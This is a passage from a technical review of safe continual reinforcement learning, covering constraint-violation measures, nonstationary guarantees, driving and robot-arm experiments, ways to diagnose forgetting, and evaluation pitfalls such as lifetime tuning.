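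Turning off the noise would prevent those crashes, but the robot would then learn little about which speeds the new floor allows.

### What an average-cost limit permits

The safe algorithms that Coursey and colleagues tested had a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. Over 1,000 episodes, an agent can meet that limit even if ten episodes have a cost of 2,000 each and the rest have a cost of zero, since the average is 20. For the arm with the mug, a cost of 2,000 means the mug lies flat for about 22 steps. If the ten bad episodes come right after a change in conditions, the average hides the period when the robot was unsafe.

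Strictly speaking, a constrained Markov decision process limits the expected cost of each policy, so a policy with an expected cost of 2,000 breaks the limit whatever other policies do. The trouble comes from adding up violations across a learner's successive policies. There are two ways to do this:

$$V_{\text{weak}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big), \qquad V_{\text{strong}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\ J_C(\pi_k) - d\big).$$

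Here $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$, and $J_C$ and $d$ are again the expected cost and its limit. If the costs in the example are expected costs, the strong sum is 19,750, but the weak sum is −5,000, which looks like a large safety margin. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) calls this effect "error cancellations".

Primal-dual methods, a popular approach, adjust a policy and a Lagrange multiplier together. According to Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, earlier guarantees for these methods covered only the weak sum of violations, in which overcautious episodes cancel out unsafe ones. An agent that alternated between overcautious and unsafe policies could have a weak sum of zero even though every second episode was unsafe. This can happen in practice because the policy and multiplier tend to oscillate around the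 solution without settling on it.

Müller and colleagues damp the oscillation by rewarding randomness in the policy and penalising large multipliers. They prove that the strong sum then grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average violation shrinks towards zero. Their proof covers problems with a finite number of states and conditions that never change. Even then, a single episode can still violate the constraint badly, because $J_C$ is an average.

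### Guarantees for problems that drift

Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, extended the theory to changing conditions. They had first released the work in 2022. In their setting, the dynamics, rewards and safety signal may all change from one episode to the next, provided the total change stays within a known variation budget. If $\theta_h^m$ describes one of these quantities at step $h$ of episode $m$, its variation over $M$ episodes of $H$ steps is

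$$\sum_{m=2}^{M}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \lVert \theta_h^m - \theta_h^{m-1} \rVert_2.$$

A floor that gets wet once and stays wet adds to this sum only once. A second budget measures how much the best policy changes between episodes. The guarantee depends on $B$, the total of the two.

Old data may mislead the agent after conditions change, so at fixed intervals the algorithm discards the experience it uses to estimate reward and safety. At separate intervals, it resets the policy to choose every action with equal probability.

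To prove long-run safety, Ding and Lavaei require one of two conditions:

- The agent knows how much the dynamics and the safety signal will vary within each period between restarts, and every episode has at least one policy that meets the limit.
- The agent knows a margin $\gamma$ such that every episode has a policy that beats the limit by at least $\gamma$.

With the margin, the ideal multiplier never exceeds $H/\gamma$, so the algorithm can safely cap its own multiplier at $2H/\gamma$. Without the margin, there may be no finite cap. The algorithm then penalises large multipliers and uses what is known about the drift to make optimistic estimates of safety, so that a large multiplier can't magnify estimation errors.

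For problems with a finite number of states and a known margin, the bounds on regret and total violation both grow as $M^{2/3}B^{1/3}$, where $M$ is the number of episodes and $B$ is the total change in conditions, omitting factors for the problem size, the margin and logarithms. If those factors are all 1, $M = 10{,}000$ and $B = 1$, the total violation is at most 464, or 0.046 per episode. Raising $B$ to 8 doubles the bound. If conditions keep drifting at a constant rate, $B$ grows in proportion to $M$, and so does the bound, so the average violation per episode need not shrink.

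In the same example, the policy resets every 464 episodes when $B = 1$ and every 116 episodes when $B = 8$, so a real robot would return to random actions about 22 or 86 times, respectively. The theorem allows this because it limits only the total violation, measured as a weak sum in which safe episodes can make up for unsafe ones. Ding and Lavaei justify using the weak sum with supply chains and energy systems, where a surplus at one time can offset a shortage at another. But they also give collision avoidance in driving as a motivation, and the justification fails there because driving safely in one episode does not offset a collision in another.

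The agent must also know the budgets in advance, which is difficult when the changes are unforeseen. The algorithms in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (2023) also restart at intervals calculated from a variation budget.

When an adversary chooses the constraints and can change them without limit, no learner can guarantee that both its regret and its constraint violation grow more slowly than the number of episodes. Regret here compares the learner with the best policy that meets the constraints on average. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2009 proof of this result by Mannor and colleagues.

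Stradi and colleagues therefore let their guarantee weaken as conditions become less stable. Over $T$ episodes, regret and violation grow roughly as $\sqrt{T} + C$. They measure violation with the strong sum, so safe episodes can't offset unsafe ones. The "corruption" $C$ is the total distance of each episode's average rewards and costs from one fixed reference, chosen to minimize that total.

A lasting change increases the corruption $C$ much more than it increases the variation. Suppose the cost of one action rises permanently by 0.1 halfway through 10,000 episodes. This adds 0.1 to the variation, but it makes $C$ equal to 500, because any single reference that fits half the episodes is off by 0.1 in each of the other 5,000. If the rise lasts only 100 episodes, $C$ is 10. The guarantee is therefore more useful for temporary disturbances than for permanent changes. It also assumes fixed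 dynamics, so it does not cover the wet floor. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) studies a simpler problem without states and looks for bounds that worsen only when the constraints change, not when the rewards do.

### Constraints that change with the traffic

Four papers from 2026 present methods meant to shorten the lag or make the agent more careful during it. All four have the same sole author, who signs as Timofey, Timothy or Tim Tomashevskiy of McMaster University and also wrote a survey of the field, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (2026). All the experiments use the driving simulator highway-env, mostly its merging task, in which a car has to join a highway among other vehicles. The results below therefore come from one line of research and have not been independently replicated.

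The first method, LILAC+, represents conditions as a context of traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise. It predicts how the context will change and adapts three kinds of constraint. Context-based constraints set quantities such as the gap to the car ahead. Adaptation-speed constraints become stricter when conditions may change faster than the agent can follow. Soft-to-hard constraints turn a total cost budget into a limit for each step.

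Tomashevskiy compared LILAC+ with fixed constraints and with no constraints, under strong changes in traffic, in 30 runs from ten random seeds:

| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints removed 97% of the violations. LILAC+ removed about two-thirds of the rest but earned 8% less reward. Stricter fixed constraints might have had a similar effect, and the main comparison includes only one fixed setting. However, LILAC+ kept slightly less clearance from other cars than the fixed constraints did, so it wasn't simply keeping a greater distance everywhere.

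A more serious limitation is that LILAC+ reads the current context directly from the simulator, so it doesn't have to infer from experience that traffic has become denser or a sensor noisier. The experiment therefore removes most of the detection delay that a real car would face. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that inaccurate detection or prediction could make the constraints wrong, especially after abrupt or unfamiliar changes.

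The soft-to-hard idea is the subject of a separate paper, Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*. It uses a runtime shield, a layer that replaces unsafe actions before the car carries them out. The basic limit at step $t$ divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps:

$$\tau_t = \frac{B_0 - C_t}{T - t},$$

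where $B_0$ is the budget for the episode, $C_t$ is the cost so far and $T$ is the length of the episode. Dense or rapidly changing traffic lowers the limit further. A budget of 25 over 500 steps gives an initial limit of 0.05 per step.

This prevents an early burst of cost. But the basic limit falls only after an action exceeds it, whereas according to the paper the limit tightens as cost accumulates. A step that costs exactly $\tau_t$ leaves the basic limit unchanged, and a step that costs less raises it. After 499 steps without cost, the agent could incur the whole 25 on the last one, unless traffic conditions lowered the limit.

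Across four road layouts, adding the shield to the policy reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. This shows that filtering actions helps, but not that limits derived from a budget work better than fixed ones.

### Can the agent adapt in time?

Tomashevskiy's work on adjustment speed looks directly at the lag. A network summarises recent experience as a context vector $\hat\kappa_t$, and another predicts the vector $\Delta$ steps ahead. The method then calculates the ratio

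$$\rho_t = \frac{\lVert \hat\kappa_{t+\Delta} - \hat\kappa_t \rVert}{C_{\text{adapt}}}.$$

The ratio is the size of the predicted change divided by $C_{\text{adapt}}$, a threshold based on changes from which the agent recovered quickly enough in the past. If the predicted change is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.4, the ratio is 1.5. Any ratio above 1 makes the safety limit stricter, and risky actions are penalized more heavily, blocked by a shield, or both.

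In ten runs per method, the share of unsafe steps in the first 1,000 steps after a change was 6.9% for the baseline, 5.6% with the penalty alone, 5.1% with the shield alone and 4.4% with both. Between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after a change, the shield alone did best, at 3.1%, compared with 4.0% for the combination and 7.0% for the baseline. The confidence intervals for the shield alone and the combination overlap in the first 1,000 steps, so it is uncertain which of the two was safer in that period.

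These figures don't really measure recovery from a change. The traffic had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so a window of 1,000 steps after one change contained about 500 others. As a result, the baseline was no worse in the early window than in the late one. Even in the most stable setting tested, the traffic changed about every 100 steps. The paper acknowledges that the windows overlap with further changes. The experiment is evidence that the safety layer helps in constantly changing traffic, but testing adaptation lag would require enough time between changes for the agent to recover. The paper also gives no full analysis of task performance, so it is unclear how much the extra caution reduced driving ability.

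### Forecasting the constraint

The fourth paper, *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), uses a more realistic setting in which conditions change only between episodes. The agent infers the context from the first moves of an episode instead of reading it from the simulator.

It then predicts at least the next ten contexts, with a region of uncertainty around each prediction. Past errors determine the size of the region, so that it would have contained the true context in a chosen share of earlier episodes. Another model makes a pessimistic prediction of the future clearance from other cars. The agent simulates several sequences of actions and keeps those that remain safe for the worst context it samples from the region. If none is safe, it takes a cautious action, such as braking in its lane.

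The table shows what each part contributed when the context had a 30% chance of changing after each episode. The figures are averages over DQN and PPO, with three random seeds for each.

| Variant | Collision rate | Reward | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 17.52% | 10.47 | 19.36 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 | 27.52 |
| Constraint based on context alone | 2.74% | 10.91 | 16.33 |
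| Forecasts without the calibrated region | 2.03% | 10.51 | 15.75 |
| Full method | 0.21% | 11.73 | 13.78 |

Forecasting alone reduced collisions only slightly, from 2.74% to 2.03%. Allowing for forecast errors then reduced them by a factor of ten. This makes sense because the context changed at random times that no forecaster could predict, so preparing for several possible contexts was more useful than relying on one.

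The full method also earned the most reward, so there was no trade-off between safety and performance here. But it drove closer to other cars than any other variant did. Its low collision rate therefore depends on accurately predicting how those cars behave, and cars in a simulator are unusually predictable.

The paper reports conflicting collision rates for merging. In its detailed results, the merging rate averages 11.76% without the safety layer and 0.34% with it. Its summary across road layouts gives those figures for the highway layout instead, and lists 14.76% and 1.88% for merging. At least one table must have the wrong label or numbers. The method greatly reduces collisions either way, but the size of the improvement on each road layout is uncertain.

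### A real arm after training in simulation

*Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied adaptation on a physical robot. Engineers often train policies in simulation because mistakes there don't damage hardware. The simulator never matches the real robot exactly, so they randomise the simulator's physical properties during training, and the policy learns to cope with a wide range of possible robots.

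A fixed policy that works for many robots is robust, but it is usually inefficient on the one robot it controls. A policy that keeps learning after deployment can fit that robot better and adapt as the robot wears, but it may try dangerous actions on real hardware.

Josifovski and colleagues trained a policy for an industrial arm in simulation, varying the stiffness and damping of its joints from 10 to 1,000. They later found that values of 10 and 20 reproduced the real arm's behaviour well. Both values are at the bottom of the range, so the policy probably trained mostly on simulated arms quite unlike the real one.

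Their method, called safe continual domain adaptation, has two parts. One is a constrained learning rule with three modes:

1. If cost is clearly above its limit, the update only reduces cost.
2. If cost is clearly below the limit, the update only increases reward.
3. If cost is close to the limit, the update combines both goals. Where they conflict, it removes from each the component that works against the other.

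The other part is elastic weight consolidation, applied to the general policy learned in simulation.

In the first task, the arm used two joints to reach one of four targets and hold its position. An episode ended with a cost if a joint reached its rotation limit. For adaptation, the researchers reduced the cost limit to a tenth of the value used in simulation and gave the arm 100 episodes on each target in turn, at most 17 minutes of movement per target. They also tested versions without the safety rule, without weight consolidation, and without either.

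When the arm adapted for reward alone, it learned to move faster, overshot its targets and hit the joint limits. It didn't recover during the test, with or without weight consolidation. The versions with the safety rule kept cost within the limits on average, sometimes by approaching the target more slowly or avoiding a target too close to a joint limit.

With the safety part but no weight consolidation, the arm adjusted quickly to each new target but then did worse on the others. With both parts, it improved on its current target and kept most of its general ability. Only this version had a better combined score for reward and cost, averaged over all the targets, than the unadapted policy.

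When the original policy was poor on a target, weight consolidation made the arm take longer to become safe, because the penalty kept the new policy close to the original. Protection against forgetting can therefore prolong unsafe behaviour after a change. The strength of the penalty controls the trade-off between preventing forgetting and becoming safe quickly.

The second task was to grasp a five-centimetre box without hitting its stand or the joint limits. On the real arm, success rose from 20% before adaptation to 60% afterwards, while the average cost per step fell from 0.1 to zero. The results cover five seeds, and every success rate is a multiple of 20%, so the improvement may mean three successful grasps instead of one. The zero cost was measured in tests after adaptation, so it doesn't show whether the arm had any collisions while it was learning. The researchers compared only the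 unadapted policy and the complete method, so the results don't show which part of the method helped with grasping.

Josifovski and colleagues tested the move from simulation to reality and the switch between targets, but not a real arm whose joints wear out with use. They assume that any later change will stay within the range covered in simulation. Their method can't detect such a change, so someone has to notice it and start the adaptation. Until then, the arm keeps running its old policy.

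## How the causes of a failure are told apart

Suppose a robot arm returns to an old task and knocks over a mug. It may have forgotten how to avoid the mug, it may never have learned, or conditions on the table may have changed. The remedy depends on the cause, and the wrong remedy can do harm. Elastic weight consolidation protects old behaviour, so it can prolong safety violations when conditions have changed. A reset removes negative transfer from earlier tasks but also erases safe behaviour learned in them.

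### Success by task and stage

After each task in the sequence, the experimenter freezes the policy and tests it on every task. The basic record of these tests is a matrix in which $R_{i,j}$ is the success rate on task $j$ just after training on task $i$. The numbers below are invented, but the failure on task 2 resembles the failure on push-wall after sweep-into.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
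| After training on task 1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| After training on task 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| After training on task 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Fresh agent, trained on this task alone | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The agent's final average is 0.37, compared with 0.87 for fresh agents. To see where the missing 0.5 went, let $N$ be the number of tasks and define forgetting as $F_j = R_{j,j} - R_{N,j}$. With $T_j$ for transfer, as before, final success on each task is

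$$R_{N,j} = R_j^{\text{single}} + T_j - F_j.$$

On task 1 this is $0.9 + 0 - 0.8 = 0.1$, so the whole loss is due to forgetting. On task 2 it is $0.8 - 0.7 - 0 = 0.1$, so the whole loss is due to negative transfer. Task 2 shows no forgetting only because the agent never learned it. The average loss over the three tasks is 0.5, of which 0.27 is due to forgetting and 0.23 to negative transfer.

Perfect retention would raise the final average to 0.63 but leave task 2 unlearned. Removing only the negative transfer might not raise the average at all, because the agent could learn task 2 and then forget it while training on task 3. Ahn and colleagues reasoned similarly about their long sequences. Behavioural cloning forgot about as little as Reset and Distill but ended with lower success, so they attributed the lower success to negative transfer.

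Because retained success doesn't imply retained safety, the experimenter also needs a second matrix with the same layout, which records cost instead of success.

### Forgetting formulas that disagree

*Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Simple Recipe Works* both measure forgetting from the score just after training on a task, as $F_j$ does. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reports that measure too, along with one that starts from the best score the agent ever had on the task before the final stage:

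$$\max_{j \le t \le N-1} R_{t,j} - R_{N,j}.$$

Suppose the success rate on a task is 0.5 just after training, rises to 0.8 after practice on a related task, and ends at 0.4. Forgetting is 0.1 by the first formula and 0.4 by the second.

The formula printed in the Reset and Distill paper also takes a maximum, but over the wrong stages. For task $i$ it uses $R_{l,i}$ with $l$ from 1 to $i-1$, which stops just before the agent trains on the task. In the example, it gives no value for task 1, −0.1 for task 2 and −0.9 for task 3. The published results can't have come from this formula, because fine-tuning with SAC had an average forgetting of 0.900 on the Easy sequence, and the formula could only give that value if the agents had mastered tasks before training on them. The range was probably meant to run up to the stage before the final test.

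The paper also describes the average as covering all eight tasks. But the agent has had no time to forget the last one, so an average over eight could hardly exceed 7/8, or 0.875. The average presumably covers only the first seven. Combining the paper's forgetting and transfer figures in the equation above therefore requires multiplying the forgetting by 7/8 first.

None of these formulas shows which later task caused the forgetting. *Don't Forget the Critic* (2026) measures how much training on one task changes the return on another, as a fraction of the best return on the affected task. For task 1 in the example, this change is $-0.6/0.9 = -0.67$ from training on task 2 and $-0.22$ from training on task 3. Most of the forgetting therefore happened during task 2, even though the agent learned almost nothing on that task.

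"Forward transfer" is also ambiguous. Many studies use it to mean learning speed, but *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity* and *Simple Recipe Works* use it to mean success on a task before the agent has trained on it. If an untrained network scores zero on every task, the second measure is zero for task 2 and does not indicate that the agent will fail to learn it.

Tests at the end of each task can also miss failures that occur between tests. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a "stability gap", in which performance on old tasks drops sharply when training on a new one begins and later recovers. If success on the first task falls from 0.9 to 0.2 during training on the second and recovers to 0.85 by the end, the end-of-task tests show forgetting of only 0.05. A robot that had to do both tasks during that period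 would have been unreliable, so the experimenter should also test frozen copies of the policy at intervals during training.

### Runs that separate the causes

The procedure below starts with the runs that rule out the most.

1. Train a fresh agent on each task with the same budget and the same cost limit. If it fails too, the task is too hard or the limit conflicts with it, and lifelong learning isn't to blame.
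2. Fill in the success and cost matrices, and save a copy of the policy at the end of each task.
3. If the agent never learned a task, repeat that stage with a fresh network, and then with a network that has trained only on the preceding task.
4. If the agent learned a task and later failed at it, run the saved copy and the current policy under present conditions.
5. Plot cost against the time since each change of task, for the current policy, the saved copy and a fresh agent.
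6. If violations return although the task hasn't changed, put the policy into stored hazardous states in a simulator and record what it does.

| Cause | Expected result | What else produces the same symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing parameters without constraints | An old policy's cost rises when the shared parameters change, and training on all tasks together also breaks the limit | Forgetting of safe behaviour |
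| Negative transfer | A fresh network learns the task, but one that has trained only on the preceding task does not | Loss of plasticity |
| Loss of plasticity | A fresh network learns the task, but the old one fails whichever task came before | Negative transfer |
| Forgetting of safe behaviour | The saved copy stays within the limit and the current policy exceeds it | Slow adaptation, or failure to recognise the task |
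| Forgetting of hazards | Violations return on an unchanged task after hazards have become rare in the training data | A penalty on cost that has fallen to zero |
| Violations during adaptation | Cost jumps at a change and then declines, and the saved copy is unsafe too | Forgetting of safe behaviour |

Negative transfer and loss of plasticity are easy to confuse because a reset fixes both. The shortened history in step 3 separates them better. Suppose a fresh network reaches 0.8 on a late task, one trained only on the preceding task reaches 0.7, and one trained on the full history reaches 0.1. Most of the harm then depends on the long history, which suggests loss of plasticity, although a task from further back could also be responsible. To check, the experimenter can introduce the same new task at later and later points in the sequence, with different tasks before it. Meinert and colleagues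 cite a replay method, CLEAR, that passed a test of this kind by learning a new task about equally fast whenever it was introduced.

Measurements inside the network are less useful for telling causes apart, because they conflicted on the push-wall task. Dormant neurons and feature rank suggested that the network had lost plasticity, while Hessian rank and weight changes suggested that it had not.

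A spike in cost when a task returns could be due to forgetting or to slow adaptation, and running the saved copy can show which. Suppose the arm tipped the mug for 5 steps per episode at the end of its first visit to the button task, and for 60 when it came back. If the saved copy still tips it for about 5, the arm has forgotten; if it also tips it for 60, conditions have changed. Coursey and colleagues aligned cost with task changes and interpreted the second spike on the button task as forgetting, but they don't report running a saved copy. A spike well below the fresh agent's curve means that some safe behaviour survived.

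An agent can also keep the right behaviour but fail to use it. Meinert and colleagues distinguish forgetting from "objective interference", in which the same observation calls for different actions under different objectives and the agent can't tell which objective applies. If telling the agent which task it faces restores its old performance, it had kept the behaviour. Meinert and colleagues also don't count deliberately discarding knowledge of little value as a failure of stability when an agent has limited memory. This exception needs care when safety matters, because knowledge of a rare hazard can look worthless for years.

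An experimenter can separate forgetting from unconstrained sharing by training one policy on all the tasks together. If that policy is safe and the sequentially trained one isn't, forgetting is the better explanation. In the two-task example from the section on shared parameters, joint training would also break the first task's limit, so remembering that task perfectly wouldn't help.

The probe in step 6 tests the policy's behaviour around hazards, which a measure such as DiffHz does not, since it tests only whether a generative memory still represents the danger. The stored states should include near misses, because a policy may avoid the exact positions that led to past accidents and still be unsafe close to them.

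These tests can also reveal several causes at once, and their effects needn't be additive. For example, an agent that has lost some plasticity may still learn a new task if the previous task was helpful, but fail if it was harmful.

### How good scores hide bad policies

*Self-Composing Policies* notes that methods which store separate parameters for each task avoid forgetting by construction under its assumptions, one of which is that the agent knows which task it faces. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026) compares two such methods. Both had zero measured forgetting throughout, but on one benchmark both learned some second-round tasks more slowly than the reference, a slowdown that the averages had hidden. The paper also warns that its task-by-task table for that benchmark comes from an earlier set of results. That table averages about 0.62, so it can't explain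 the headline figure of 0.73.

A low forgetting score can also mean that there was little to forget. On the coffee mug tasks, the three methods with the lowest normalised forgetting in Coursey and colleagues' results also had the three lowest success rates:

| Method | Normalised forgetting | Success |
|---|---|---|
| CPPO-PID | −0.618 | 1% |
| PPO-Lag | 0.025 | 12% |
| Safe EWC | 0.070 | 14% |
| PPO with EWC | 0.366 | 88% |
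| PPO | 0.440 | 89% |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 0.510 | 79% |
| CPO | 0.560 | 85% |

CPPO-PID appears to have improved between visits to a task, but its score is the ratio of two very small numbers, so the apparent improvement may mean little. Low cost can also mislead, because a policy that never moves can achieve it. A motionless policy is therefore a useful baseline, and a method that barely beats it on success shouldn't get credit for safety.

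Averaging over random seeds can hide a dangerous controller. If the cost limit is 25, and four seeds have a cost of 5 while the fifth has a cost of 100, the average is 24. That meets the limit, even though one controller in five exceeds it fourfold. Reporting the worst seed alongside the mean reveals the violation and requires no extra runs.

Experiments also give agents help that they won't have after deployment. EWC, for example, stores its weights and Fisher information when it receives a signal at each task boundary. According to Meinert and colleagues, the agents that learned several Atari games with EWC also relied on scheduled blocks of games, a way to recognise the current game, separate replay buffers, and some parameters specific to each game. Running the same agent with the boundary signal delayed or removed would show how much it depends on that signal.

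Resets to a starting state hide the lasting effects of mistakes. In the mug experiments, the simulator puts everything back, including the mug, after each 500-step episode. The total penalty for a spill therefore can't exceed $500 \times 90 = 45{,}000$, and the arm never has to work around a puddle. Meinert and colleagues want continual learning to be evaluated without such resets, supplied task labels or boundaries, or a separate training phase.

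A runtime filter, such as the shield that cut collisions in Tomashevskiy's driving experiments, can hide a policy that is getting worse. Suppose a filter catches every unsafe action, and the share of actions it has to replace rises from 1% to 30% over a sequence of tasks. The robot commits no violations at either time, but the policy now depends on the filter, and any gap in the filter's model of the world is far more likely to cause a violation. The experimenter should log the actions the policy proposes as well as those the robot carries out, and should test the policy in simulation with the filter off. A filter that works well also keeps hazardous experience out of the training data, which makes it easier for the policy to forget the hazard.

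### Tuning over the whole lifetime

Every learning algorithm has settings that someone must choose, such as the learning rate and replay buffer size. Researchers usually try many combinations, run each for the agent's whole lifetime, and report the best. An engineer can't do this with a real robot, because the settings must be chosen before the robot's lifetime begins.

Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Lifetime Tuning Is Incompatible with Continual Reinforcement Learning* that tuning over an agent's whole lifetime hides the failures that researchers want to fix. They tested DQN and SAC in several environments. All the algorithms succeeded equally when tuned over the whole lifetime, but when tuning was limited to a fraction of the lifetime, recent algorithms designed for continual learning did better than the standard ones.

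An earlier version, *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2024), sets out the method. For a lifetime of $n$ steps, the experimenter tries each combination of settings for $kn/100$ steps, then keeps the best combination fixed and runs new agents for all $n$ steps.

In one experiment, DQN moved a paddle to catch falling objects for 10 million steps, and two entries in its input swapped places every 10,000 steps. With $k = 1$, a tuning trial covered only about 10 of the 1,000 swaps, and the tuned agent's performance later collapsed. Performance also collapsed when DQN balanced a pole on a cart, although the conditions of that task never changed. The researchers tried three ways of picking the best trial, including one based on the worst seed, and none prevented the collapse.

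SAC controlled a four-legged robot that had to walk for 500,000 steps and then run for another 500,000. With settings chosen from a short trial of walking, it learned to walk faster than with the default settings, but then learned almost nothing about running. DQN was tested in a grid world where the rewards for some items alternated between −1 and +2. Its settings were chosen from trials covering 20% of its lifetime, long enough to include both versions of the rewards once, but it still started well and did worse over the full lifetime.

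Tuning on short trials favours settings that learn fast. In the paddle task, tuning on one percent of the lifetime chose a learning rate of 0.001, whereas tuning on the full lifetime chose 0.0001. On the cart-pole, short-trial tuning had the agent act at random 1% of the time, compared with 10% under full-lifetime tuning. A high learning rate and little exploration suit an agent that will stop soon, but in one that keeps running they could plausibly lead to the failures described earlier, including loss of plasticity and forgetting of hazards.

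Several plasticity remedies reduced the collapse, but none was best in every setting. Penalising distance from the initial weights worked best in the grid world but made SAC worse on the four-legged robot. Layer normalisation did consistently well on the cart-pole, though it failed in the grid world.

Limited tuning might also explain part of a comparison from earlier in the report. Coursey and colleagues avoided lifetime tuning by tuning their methods only on early conditions. But they tuned the continual methods on the original conditions and the first new task, and the safe methods on the original conditions alone. The safe methods' settings therefore couldn't be chosen to reduce forgetting, which may be one reason CPO forgot so much.

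### Objections to limited tuning

Mesbahi and colleagues acknowledge that failure under such strict limits may seem obvious, but they argue that the test still separates good algorithms from bad ones because some simple remedies worked.

In the SAC experiment, the default replay buffer holds a million transitions, but the largest one available in the tuning trials held 10,000, so the tuned agent could not have had the default size however long its trial ran. Some of its failure to learn running may be due to that restriction rather than to early tuning.

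"One percent" also describes the length of each trial, not of tuning as a whole. The listed settings for DQN on the paddle task allow 960 combinations. Trying them all with ten seeds each and 100,000 steps per run would take 960 million steps, or 96 full lifetimes. No water treatment plant, one of the paper's examples, could provide that much trial and error, and a safety-critical system would violate its safety constraints in many of the trials. A realistic limit would cap the total number of steps and safety violations during tuning.

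Evidence from image classification suggests that early tuning can be good enough. Lee, Hellan and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning*, compared five ways of choosing settings for five replay methods. On average, tuning on the first task alone gave a final accuracy less than one percentage point below that from tuning on the whole sequence. The settings mattered, since accuracy varied widely across the combinations they tried.

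Some gaps were larger than that average. For one method, DER++, accuracy on a data set of everyday objects fell from 51.9% to 46.1% with first-task tuning. (The results for another method, iCaRL, are identical on two different data sets, presumably because of a copying error.) The sequences had 5 to 20 tasks, so the first task was typically 5% to 20% of the data, far more than 1%. An agent's settings also affect all its later experience, whereas a classifier's settings don't affect which images it sees next. Lee and colleagues expect first-task tuning to fail when the first task is a poor guide to the rest, which didn't happen on their benchmarks. The two studies are therefore compatible, and control looks like the harder case.

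A compromise is to tune on one sequence and test on another. *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) describes a protocol that allows repeated passes over a tuning stream but only one pass over a separate evaluation stream. *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (2024) also proposes separate tuning and evaluation phases, because the usual procedure overfits to the sequence used for scoring. Engineers could tune a robot's learning method on simulated sequences and then run it once on the real one. This allows long trials, but how well the tuning transfers depends on how closely the simulated sequences resemble the real one.

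### Newer standards

In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) object to the usual assumption that learning ends once the agent finds an optimal policy. Their objection also limits where the success matrix can be used, because the matrix assumes distinct tasks that an experimenter can bring back for testing. When a robot's joint wears out gradually, there are no distinct tasks to fill the matrix's rows, and the best substitutes are a continuous record of cost and a fixed set of test situations in simulation.

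*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning Should Be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that the best deployed agents never stop adapting, but notes that most deployed systems are trained and then kept fixed until their performance degrades enough to require retraining. This common practice provides a baseline that many experiments lack. A frozen policy can't forget anything between retrainings, so a lifelong learner with a safety limit should have to beat it on safety as well as reward.

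Meinert and colleagues offer the most detailed standard, a list of ten desirable properties that they call opinionated. To assess stability and plasticity, they want experimenters to track how well the same agent retains knowledge, revises what is outdated, relearns and learns new things at several points in its life. They know of no published evaluation that shows all ten properties together. One property is that agents weigh risks against other outcomes, but none sets a limit on safety cost, so an agent could have all ten and still act unsafely, for example by tipping over the mug.

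## What formal guarantees cover

A formal guarantee covers even situations that nobody has tested, as long as its assumptions hold there. Its value for a lifelong controller depends on which quantity it bounds, which tasks it covers, and whether it holds before an update or only after someone has checked the result. Two of the main guarantees for lifelong reinforcement learning bound reward and have little bearing on safety.

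### Regret over a stream of tasks

Amani, Yang and Cheng (2022), in *Provably Efficient Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, introduced an algorithm called UCB Lifelong Value Distillation. The version they published in 2023 is *Provably Efficient Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Representation*. Their motivating case is a household robot that receives a new request at the start of each episode. The requests may come in any order, and an adversary may even choose them in response to what the robot has done. After $K$ episodes the regret is

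$$R_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(V^*(s_k, w_k) - V^{\pi_k}(s_k, w_k)\big),$$

where $w_k$ is the task, $s_k$ is the starting state, and $V^*$ is the expected total reward of the best policy for that particular task. This is a more demanding comparison than in the 2015 theorem, which used one fixed choice for the whole sequence.

The algorithm assumes that tasks differ only in their rewards, so what the robot learns about how objects move in one task is useful in all the others. It estimates the value of each action from this shared experience and adds a bonus for actions it has little data about. It does the full calculation only for a few representative tasks, then fits one value function for every task. It repeats the calculation only after gathering enough new data, so the number of repeats grows with the logarithm of $K$.

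With high probability, and ignoring logarithms, the regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{(d^3 + d'd)\,H^4 K},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps per episode, and $d$ and $d'$ are the numbers of features that describe the dynamics and the rewards. The proof assumes that both are linear in known features, that the same features can represent the value estimates the algorithm forms, and that the algorithm knows a suitable set of representative tasks. Because all tasks share the same dynamics, the theorem doesn't cover a worn joint or a wet floor.

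Suppose $d = 10$, $d' = 50$ and $H = 100$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret cannot exceed $100K$. If the omitted constants and logarithmic factors all equal 1, the bound falls below this trivial limit only after about 15 million episodes.

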